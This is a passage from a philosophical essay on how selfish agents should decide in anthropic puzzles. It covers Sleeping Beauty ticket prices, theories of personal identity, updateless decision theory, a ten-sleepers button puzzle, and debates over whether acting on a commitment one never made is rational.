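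The psychologically selfish column is the same as the average utilitarian's, as Armstrong's original principle required, so the principle was right about psychologically selfish agents. Armstrong was wrong to apply it to every kind of selfish agent, because it compares only the payoffs of people who exist.

The physically selfish column also resembles the total utilitarian's. Multiplied by its priors, it comes to ½ − ¾x, which is half the total utilitarian's 1 − 3x/2. Halving every value doesn't change an agent's choices, so both will pay up to 67p. Armstrong notes that the factor of two matters for a person with mixed motives. If she adds the average utilitarian's column to the physically selfish one, her break-even price is about 57p. If she adds the average utilitarian's column to the total utilitarian's instead, the price is 60p, because the total utilitarian's values are larger.

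The row with only Snow White also affects the selfish version of Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher. A psychologically selfish philosopher bets at even odds on the larger universe. A physically selfish one reasons that, if the universe is small, somebody else would almost certainly have existed in her place, and she doesn't care about that person's losses. If a trillion trillion philosophers might have existed, she will bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Beluga noticed that a price of 67p has this consequence but didn't think it counted strongly against the price.

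In ordinary life, nobody could tell the two kinds of Beauty apart. Each saves for her own old age and avoids pain, and neither ever has to compare existing with being replaced by a perfect duplicate before birth. According to Armstrong, this is because "selfish" only partly defines a utility function. It covers worlds in which each person has a single continuous future, and it can be extended to other worlds in several ways. He concluded that it is pointless to argue about which extension is correct.

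A reader thought this went too far. People who had seen only sparrows, crows and pigeons would agree about which animals were birds but might disagree about whether a penguin was one. Their earlier agreement wouldn't show that the penguin question had no best answer. That seems right, but someone who thinks one kind of selfishness is the natural extension has to give a reason for preferring it, and neither the gnome nor the comparison with average utilitarians provides one.

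### Theories of personal identity as utility functions

The two columns correspond to existing philosophical theories of what makes someone the same person over time. On a bodily view, you are whoever has your body or is the same living organism. On a psychological view, you are whoever inherits your memories, beliefs and character. Either view gives you a selfish utility function if you care about exactly the people it identifies with you. Armstrong thinks we should instead start with what an agent cares about and infer from that which notion of identity is useful for it.

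Robert Nozick's "closest continuer" theory comes closest to describing the psychologically selfish Beauty. On that theory, you are whichever later person is most closely connected to you, if anyone is close enough. Armstrong extends the idea to worlds where you never existed, in which you would value the person most like you. This explains why Beauty can care about Snow White when Snow White is alone but not on tails, when both exist and Beauty herself is the closer match. An agent with such values would happily use a teleporter that scanned her, built a copy elsewhere and destroyed the original, though an agent who cared about her body might refuse.

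lackofcheese found this pattern of concern suspicious. Why should you care about people who resemble you only when you don't exist? If their resemblance matters, it should presumably matter when you are there to see it. And what should you do if two people are equally close to you? Armstrong replied that people already care about their future selves in a similar way. Most people would look after a future self who had joined a religion they thought silly. If there were also a duplicate whose choices they approved of, many would decide that the duplicate was their true self and help that one instead.

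That is a plausible description of how people might react, though it doesn't deal with ties. It also concerns people who continue an existing life. In the incubator case, Beauty would have to care about someone whose only connection to her is being exactly like her, and it is less obvious that this is still selfish.

Other theories imply different prices. On the "non-branching" view, a single future copy would be you, but if there were two, neither would be. Suppose someone who holds this view knows that a machine will copy her if the coin lands tails. She should pay nothing for the tails ticket, since she believes she won't be there to collect the prize. Armstrong considers the view mildly ridiculous, but it gives clear preferences.

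Concern can also come in degrees. Suppose Beauty counts a lone Snow White's losses at a fraction *s* of her own, because they are only nearly identical. The value of buying is then

¼ × (−x) + ¼ × s × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x)

and the break-even price is 2/(3 + s). This is 67p when *s* is 0 and 50p when *s* is 1. At *s* = ½, it is about 57p. A selfish person therefore needn't behave exactly like either a thirder or a halfer.

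Treating identity as a matter of concern also helps with an old puzzle. A young student pays a fine for overdue library books. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, and as an old woman she remembers being a lawyer but has forgotten her youth. If shared memories make people identical, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the old woman isn't the student. That is a contradiction, but there is no contradiction in the student caring about all three while the old woman cares only about the lawyer and herself.

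### An agent whose price depends on hearing a name

Both selfish utility functions are consistent, but a third way to reach 50p is inconsistent. lackofcheese described an agent who cares only about worlds where she exists and, when she doesn't know which of several people she is, averages over all the people she might be.

Suppose she doesn't yet know her name. On tails, she might be Beauty or Snow White, and the average gain is 1 − *x*. On heads, only one person exists, so she must be that person, and she loses *x*. She gives each side of the coin a weight of one half, so she pays up to 50p.

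If she then learns that she is Snow White, she stops caring about the world where only Beauty exists. The worlds she still cares about have prior probabilities of 1/4 for heads and 1/2 for tails, so she will pay up to 67p. The same reasoning applies if she learns that she is Beauty. She therefore knows in advance that she will pay up to 67p whichever name she hears, even though the name is irrelevant to the ticket. In *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a comment makes the same objection using cells instead of names.

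This makes her easy to exploit. Suppose she already owns a ticket. Before she knows her name, a trader offers her 55p for it, and she accepts because it is worth only 50p to her. The trader then reveals her name and offers to sell the ticket back for 60p. She now values it at 67p, so she buys it. She has the same ticket as before and 5p less, however the coin landed.

Armstrong first thought that linked decisions would remove the problem, and that he could construct a similar problem for agents who pay 67p. After some discussion, he concluded instead that this agent doesn't have a proper utility function over worlds. While she doesn't know her name, she counts a lone person's loss in full, whoever that person is. But whichever name she has, she has reason to count only one of the two heads worlds. If she averaged the attitudes she would have under the two names, she would give each heads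 world half weight and pay 67p throughout. lackofcheese agreed that the objection applies to this way of averaging, but not to everyone who pays 50p.

The psychologically selfish Beauty avoids this problem. After she learns her name, she still cares about Snow White in the world where Snow White is alone, so her price stays at 50p. The physically selfish Beauty never cared about that world, and her price stays at 67p.

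Fixed utility functions also help with Dai's question about Room 1. Suppose Beauty decides before learning her room to value whoever exists on heads, and only Beauty on tails. Her break-even price for the heads ticket in Room 1 is 67p, the solution to ½ × (1 − x) + ¼ × (−x) = 0. Learning the room number doesn't change whom she values, so under UDT she keeps to that price. A physically selfish Beauty instead gives a weight of ¼ to both the heads world where she exists and the tails world where she is in Room 1, so her break-even price is 50p before and after she learns her room.

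This solution requires a fact about which person is Beauty that doesn't depend on her room. Labelling the people this way makes the utility functions easy to write down, but there may be no such fact about perfect copies. If the machine makes two people who differ only in their rooms, "Beauty" has no meaning until somebody gives her a room number. Each person's concern for herself then has to be concern for the person in her own room, and her values do change when she learns which room that is.

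### What not existing is worth

The physically selfish Beauty's column has a zero for the world with only Snow White. That might look like a claim that not existing is neither good nor bad, but any other constant would give the same price. If Beauty assigns a value *C* to every world without her, a policy of buying is worth

¼ × C + ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x)

and a policy of refusing is worth ¼ × C. The constant cancels when she compares them. Her price is 67p because nothing Snow White does can change *C*, whether *C* is large or small.

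Calculating this way is demanding, though, because she has to judge a policy as if she didn't know whether she would ever exist. Philosophers often ask people to imagine not knowing their place in society, but Armstrong doubts that this kind of ignorance can extend to one's own existence. A physically selfish person who refused to imagine such ignorance would still have to choose between SSA and SIA.

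lackofcheese pointed out that the constant matters whenever an agent's decision can affect whether it exists. Suppose, for example, that the machine always creates Beauty on tails. On heads, it creates her only if it predicts that she would pay it £10 after waking. Let *L* be what her life is worth to her in pounds, before any payment. A policy of paying is worth L − 10, because she exists and pays however the coin lands. A policy of refusing is worth ½L + ½C. Paying is better if L − C is more than £20.

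She refuses to pay if she thinks never existing would have been just as good as living, and pays if she thinks it would have been much worse. She can't work out which is right from her other selfish preferences, since they concern how her life goes once she has one. By the time she can hand over the £10, she is awake and knows that the machine has created her, so keeping the money can no longer put her existence at risk.

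## Should a selfish agent that never bound itself follow the policy anyway?

The machine created Beauty because it predicted she would pay it £10, and now she is holding the money. She may accept that paying was the better policy for her, and wish she had been able to commit to it. But she never did, and paying now would only make her £10 poorer.

Even if a selfish agent benefits from becoming updateless while it still has something to gain, it doesn't follow that a located agent, one that has learned which person it is, has reason to follow a policy it would have chosen earlier but never did. Even a CDT agent accepts the first claim for predictions and copies still to come. Similarly, it would have been sensible last January to insure your house for the year, but if you didn't, and the house is still standing in December, you have no obvious reason to send an insurance company the premium.

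### Ten sleepers and two buttons

The forum member cousin_it devised a simpler version of Chris Leong's Evil Genie puzzle. In Leong's puzzle, a genie lets you wish for either a perfect life or a pelting with eggs. If you would wish for the perfect life, many near-copies of you also exist, and they make the same wish and fare badly. If you wish for the eggs, you can infer that you are the original, and you regret missing the perfect life. But you also regret wishing for the perfect life, because you can then infer that you are almost certainly a near-copy.

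The simpler version involves no copies or predictions. Experimenters explain the rules to ten selfish people and put them to sleep. They wake one at random and offer her two buttons. Button 1 gives her a mild electric shock and ends the experiment. Button 2 gives her a candy bar, after which the experimenters wake the other nine in separate rooms and offer each the same two buttons. For those nine, button 1 does nothing and button 2 gives a shock. Nobody who wakes can tell whether she is the first. A shock counts as −1 and a candy bar as +1.

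| First person presses | The others would press | First person gets | Each of the others gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button 1 | Button 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Button 2 | Button 2 | +1 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Button 2 | Button 1 | +1 | 0 | +0.1 |

Since they all see the same thing on waking, a policy has to make them all press the same button, which leaves only the top two rows. Before going to sleep, each of them would rather that everybody pressed button 1, and cousin_it says UDT recommends this. He grants that pressing it would feel regrettable. If everyone follows the policy, anybody who wakes and has a choice must be the first, and she gets a shock when she could have had candy.

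This regret rests on an unreliable inference, though. The first person has no direct evidence that she is first, and infers it from the assumption that everybody presses button 1. If she then presses button 2, nine more people wake up. If they reason as she did, each concludes that she herself is first and gives herself a shock, so nine of the ten people who trust the inference are wrong. Leong made the related objection that pressing button 1 doesn't show you are first unless the others choose as you do.

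Suppose instead that she takes the others' choices as given and each would press button 2 with probability *q*. The night before, she has a 1/10 chance of being first, in which case button 2 is better for her by 2 units. She has a 9*q*/10 chance of waking later, in which case button 2 is worse for her by 1 unit. So button 2 is better for her when *q* is below 2/9. She should break the policy if she expects the others to follow it, but if she expects most of them to break it, self-interest alone is reason to press button 1.

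Randomising doesn't remove the temptation. If each person presses button 2 with probability q, the ten together get 2q − 1 − 9q². The best policy is therefore q = 1/9, which gives about −0.089 per person. Someone who wakes under this policy is equally likely to be first or not. If her choice has no bearing on the others', pressing button 2 is worth 0 to her and pressing button 1 is worth −½, so she still prefers button 2.

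*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a short forum post, explains why earlier examples didn't have this problem. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only her own policy. If all the players have the same utility function, as Psy-Kosh's deciders do, then it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to use UDT, and this gives them all the highest expected utility they can get. The post notes that this doesn't hold in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cousin_it told Leong that it doesn't hold for the selfish sleepers either.

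If the experimenters tell people whether they are first, a policy can assign button 2 to the first person and button 1 to everybody else, and the conflict disappears. It returns if button 2 instead gives the first person candy and shocks the other nine in their sleep. The policies are still worth −0.1 and −0.8 beforehand. But the first person knows she is first, and the others have no choice that could be linked to hers. Like Left with her unit of pleasure, she gains by doing what nobody would have wanted the chosen person to do.

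### Reasons to take the shock

The simplest reason to follow the policy is that she has learned nothing that shows it was bad. She knew last night that somebody would be first, and she preferred that whoever it was take the shock.

Carlsmith illustrates the appeal of following the policy anyway with Parfit's hitchhiker. You are stranded in the desert without cash. A selfish driver who is very good at predicting people will take you to the city only if he predicts that you will pay him $10,000 when you get there, though by then he can't make you. In the desert, you would gladly strap on a bomb that would blow off your arm if you failed to pay. Carlsmith asks why you should need the bomb when you could learn to keep commitments instead. To set aside gratitude and promises, he suggests replacing the driver with a mean, unconscious machine, and paying the money with burning it.

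But the hitchhiker is alive because of her policy, while the first sleeper gets only the shock from hers, and the person who might have received something in her place is someone else. So a selfish person could pay the driver and still press button 2.

Another reason is that anybody could claim the same exemption. Suppose the sleepers agree that the chosen person should take the shock unless she would rather not once she knows she was chosen. Only the chosen person ever has to take the shock, so this is the same as the policy worth −0.8. In cousin_it's original version, the harm is immediate because the nine others wake up and exempt themselves too. In the revised version, the others never get to choose, so the first person loses nothing by exempting herself. She can admit that a rule allowing her exemption is bad and still ask why that should matter to her.

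Benya's answer to this kind of question doesn't depend on anyone having had a chance to commit. Suppose Omega says it tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. Everybody has always seen a blue sky, so it seems nobody has ever had an incentive to become someone who pays in this version of counterfactual mugging. In 2010, Benya concluded from this that you shouldn't pay.

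Benya later came to the opposite view. If the coin had landed the other way, you would never have existed, but there would still have been a fact about what you would have decided, just as there is a fact about what a program would return for an input that nobody gives it. Omega could have worked out that fact and acted on it without simulating you. A merely possible person can't tell that she is merely possible, so the rule "I am conscious, so I exist, so I can ignore the other outcome of the coin" can't be limited to people who exist. Merely possible people follow it too, and their decisions can affect the real world.

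One reader thought the agent might have had an incentive to commit after all, since somebody who commits early enough may know that the sky is blue without knowing that Omega's offer will depend on it. That would make the blue-sky case like ordinary cases of commitment. Benya's argument has a bigger gap when the agent is selfish. It shows that a merely possible person's decision can matter to somebody, but an egoist under a blue sky can ask why it should matter to *her* what Omega would have given a person under a green one. Another forum member observed that if people don't care what happens in worlds where they don't exist, the blue-sky and green-sky people have conflicting interests and would have to bargain.

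Benya also gives an example in which updating leads to a plainly bad result. Omega put you and some friends into suspension. It wakes you in 2100 and hands you a box with a red button that, if pressed, will kill all of you painfully. Omega explains that either humanity is flourishing and Omega predicted that you would press the button, or humanity has died out and Omega predicted that you wouldn't. In any other case, it would have woken you without giving you the button.

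Suppose that humanity's survival is worth 1,000 and your painful death −1, that survival and extinction were equally likely, and that one in a hundred of Omega's predictions is wrong.

| How the agent evaluates the button | Press | Don't press |
|---|---|---|
| From the prior | 499.5 | 500 |
| After updating on having the button | 989 | 10 |
| From the prior, with worlds where she has no button counted as zero | 494.5 | 5 |

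The updating agent reasons that if she presses, humanity has almost certainly survived. But pressing doesn't help humanity, whose chances of survival were always even. It only adds a painful death and changes which of the two worlds she is likely to get the button in. A reader thought that anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem ought to press. The reply was to consider what you would commit to before the story began. You would have a reason to commit to taking one box, because that gets the million put in it, but committing to press wouldn't change humanity's chances.

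In the third row, Benya tries to rescue updating by treating it as a kind of indifference. This agent keeps the prior but doesn't care about any world where nobody is in her exact situation. The agent's figures are half the updating agent's, so she presses too. Benya admits that somebody could have such values, and that under UDT she should then press. But she would have to be "super-selfish", caring nothing for a version of herself who was identical until five seconds ago and then didn't get the button. Benya thinks that these values are wacky and that you don't have them.

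That may be true of most readers, but Left came close to it when she stopped caring about Right after hearing an offer that Right didn't hear. Benya's argument is strong against people who care about a wider range of possible worlds and update anyway, but it gives a complete egoist no reason to widen her concern.

### "But I never committed myself"

Dai put the egoist's reply most clearly when discussing a puzzle about a bomb. You must take one of two boxes, and taking the right box costs you a little. A predictor that is almost never wrong puts a bomb in the left box if it expects you to take the right one. You see the bomb in the left box. Judged beforehand, a policy of taking the left box even when you can see a bomb in it is excellent, because if you have that policy you will almost never find a bomb there and will never have to pay.

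In Dai's version, the predictor works by simulating you, so you might be the simulation. A selfish person who sees the bomb reasons that if she is the simulation, she will vanish as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, the left-hand box will burn her, so she takes the right-hand one. Another forum member pointed out that before opening her eyes, even she would have wanted to commit to taking the left-hand box. Dai agreed, but thought she could answer that she hadn't made that commitment, and that given her values it was now rational to take the right-hand box. He didn't know what to say to her unless somebody could show something wrong with her values.

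Her reply is hard to rebut because she concedes so much. She agrees about which policy was best, would have bound herself to it, and will happily bind herself before the next prediction, but she denies that any of this gives her a reason to burn.

The other forum member suggested that she could become updateless on the spot, much as Left could by freezing her values after hearing the offer. Her new utility function would count only people who had failed to commit themselves and then seen the bomb, so under UDT she should still take the box on the right. Dai replied that she would then be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, and might want to think for a long time before adopting such values. He added that people can't truly bind themselves to new values with present technology.

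People who want her to comply have to say how far back she should go for a standpoint from which to judge the policy. The ten sleepers have an earlier standpoint, since they knew the rules the night before and didn't know who would be first. Often there is no such time. Carlsmith considers a version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi, where you may never have known about Omega's game without also being able to know the digit. He asks whether we should imagine a soul waiting for a life, and whether that soul already knows any logic. If nobody was ever in the earlier position, telling someone that they would have chosen the policy is a much weaker argument than telling the sleepers that they did prefer it the night before.

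One might try to fix the standpoint by asking her to imagine not knowing which of the people who could see what she sees she is. Leong found a problem with this. There are 100 people in separate rooms, and the person in room 1 chooses for everybody:

- Option A gives her 100 units and costs each of the others 10.
- Option B gives her 50 and the others nothing.
- Option C costs everybody 1,000.

If Omega predicts that she will choose C, it makes every room red and gives everyone the same memories. Otherwise, only room 1 is red.

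If C isn't available, nobody else could ever see a red room, so she considers only herself and takes A. If C is available, any of the 100 might have seen red, so she considers them all. A is then worth 100 − 990 = −890 in total and B is worth 50, so she takes B. It is absurd that a terrible option nobody will choose should make her generous. cousin_it's solution is to decide how much you care about each person and keep those weights fixed, whatever the options are. UDT then gives the same answer whether or not C is available.

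Dai suggested to Benya, as a compromise, that a person's utility function might have two parts, an other-regarding part that is updateless and a self-regarding part that changes as she makes observations. Or she might still care about worlds in which she doesn't exist, but less than about worlds in which she does. He felt he had to consider such a compromise because being fully updateless seemed problematic to him, for the reasons he gave in *Where do selfish values come from?*

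Dai's test case is a counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $100 but the prize is only $101. A fully updateless agent pays, because the policy is worth 50 cents on average. Suppose instead that she values a dollar for the person who sees heads at a fraction *w* of a dollar for herself. She then pays only if 101*w* is greater than 100, so *w* must exceed about 99%. With the usual prize of $10,000, anything above 1% is enough. An agent with *w* at 50% would therefore pay in the usual version and refuse in Dai's. This may be why paying in the usual version looks attractive even to people who aren't fully updateless.

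The two-part agent would pay Omega out of a charity's funds for the charity's benefit, but she would keep her own $100 if the prize were for her. In the revised sleepers case, she gains 2 units by pressing button 2 but causes nine shocks to others. If she counts each of those shocks at a fraction *a* of her own, she presses button 1 when 9*a* is greater than 2, which means *a* is above about 22%. She then acts as the prior policy requires because she minds other people's pain, not because she might have been one of them.

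That seems a fair description of how many decent people would think about it. But the proposal doesn't say how to trade one part off against the other. Suppose Omega's $10,000 would go to charity and the $100 would come out of her own pocket. In the updateless part, the prize counts at half its size, since heads had a probability of ½. If her own loss also counts at half, she pays when she values a dollar for charity at more than 1% of a dollar for herself. If it counts in full because she knows the coin landed tails, the threshold is 2%. She also wouldn't be reflectively consistent, because the selfish part would still give her reasons to bind herself before each new observation.

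### Useful dispositions and the acts they produce

Before anyone had thought of UDT, philosophers were arguing about a similar question, whether it is rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire.

Carlsmith warns, as defenders of two-boxing do, that you can benefit from turning yourself into almost anything, even somebody who believes that Paris is in Ohio. He allows that an argument from self-modification might work if it covered only changes with robust advantages, or only fair cases. The sleepers' case looks fair, since the results depend on which button somebody presses and not on how she thinks.

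Derek Parfit called the gap between the disposition and the act "rational irrationality". In an example he took from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens your family to make you open the safe, and you take a drug that temporarily makes you too irrational for threats to work. It is rational to take the drug, even though you then act irrationally. Schwarz makes a similar point about blackmail in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Stormy blackmails Donald because she knows he will pay her hush money, since exposure would hurt him more. If she knew that he was irrational enough to let the story come out anyway, she would leave him alone. He would be better off, but letting the story out would still be a bad decision. On this view, the first sleeper had no reason to take the shock, despite having good reason to want to be the kind of person who would.

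David Gauthier disagreed. His "constrained maximiser" cooperates with people she expects to do the same, even when she could gain by cheating them. *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (MacIntosh, 1992) discusses how Gauthier applied the idea to nuclear deterrence. Suppose a nuclear power wants to minimise harm, and its enemy will attack unless the power really intends to retaliate. If the enemy attacks anyway, retaliation can only add to the dead. Gauthier held that forming the intention is rational because it prevents harm, and that retaliating is then rational because it expresses a rational intention. Critics replied that the intention is no longer worth having once the missiles have landed. Gauthier answered that it only had to be worth having when the agent adopted it.

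Edward McClennen's resolute chooser makes a plan and keeps to it for its own sake, without a drug or a machine. This fits Carlsmith's thought that the hitchhiker wouldn't need the bomb. MacIntosh denies that a resolution is enough. In his view, a rational act must be the best one by the preferences you hold when you act, so a rational agent who wants to retaliate tomorrow has to start *preferring* retaliation today.

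He therefore adds an unusual reason for preferring something, which is that having the preference would serve your current preferences. In his figures, retaliating would cause 50 harms, while a sincere preference for it has a 99% chance of preventing 100. So the agent should come to value retaliation for its own sake. After an attack, she retaliates willingly and doesn't regret having changed, because she now judges the change by her new preferences. If she is careful, she will adopt a preference for retaliating only against enemies whom the threat could have deterred.

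Gregory Kavka objected that a preference justified only by its usefulness to an earlier one isn't based on anything good about its object, so it is hard to see why satisfying it should matter. MacIntosh answered that having a basic preference for something is the same as its mattering to you. People are born wanting food, and they don't need a further reason to care whether they eat.

Gauthier, McClennen and MacIntosh each offer a justification to someone who adopted a disposition, a plan or a new preference beforehand. None of these justifications helps a person who went to sleep selfish and woke up the same. She has no disposition to express or plan to keep, and by MacIntosh's standard she should press button 2, because she prefers candy.

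MacIntosh could reply that such people ought to be rare. He thinks a rational agent acquires a preference as soon as she sees that having it would be useful, much as she acquires a belief on seeing the evidence. Anyone who saw the advantage last night would have woken up with the new preference. But in the revised sleepers case, there may have been no advantage to see. A sleeper who makes only herself willing to take the shock has a 1/10 chance of losing 2 units, and gets nothing in return unless the others change too. The ten would have to agree to change together or know that their decisions were linked. Someone about to be copied has an easier time, since both copies will have any change she makes in herself.

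The sleepers all do worse by being selfish, but Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, argues that this is not an objection to selfishness. A theory is directly self-defeating, in Parfit's sense, if people who successfully follow it achieve the aims it gives them less well than they could have. Most writers on the Prisoner's Dilemma already accept that the right theory of self-interest is self-defeating in this way. Fullhart thinks that such a theory can still be consistent, guide action and serve as a standard for criticism. He cites Gauthier and McClennen among those who have rejected theories for being self-defeating.

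One of his examples involves only one person, a Russian nobleman who is a fervent left-winger at 20 and knows he will be an equally fervent right-winger by 60. At 20 he can sign a binding contract to give $50,000 of his future inheritance to the left, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to the right. If he acts on his preferences at each age, he makes both donations and they cancel out, though at both ages he would rather have made neither.

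The nobleman has a good reason to be a resolute chooser in McClennen's sense, because he would prefer restraint at both 20 and 60. The first sleeper has no such reason. Once she knows she is the first sleeper, giving up the candy leaves her worse off by the only standard she has. So even someone who thinks Fullhart is too tolerant of the nobleman could accept her pressing button 2.

Carlsmith suspects that much of this dispute is verbal. Everyone agrees that it is better to be someone who pays the driver, and that you should commit to paying if you can. The remaining disagreement is over whether to call the payment rational or an irrational act that comes from a disposition worth having. The dispute does seem verbal for people who have the disposition, since they will pay whatever anyone calls it. But the unbound sleeper still has to choose a button, and calling one choice rational won't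 make her care about the nine people in the other beds.

In the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Dai worried that almost no agents would go on updating, which led him back to values like hers. He suggested that perhaps updating is correct for people with indexical values, and we happen to be among the few who have them. But then he wondered whether it is correct for *us* to have such values and, if it is, why so few other agents would have them.
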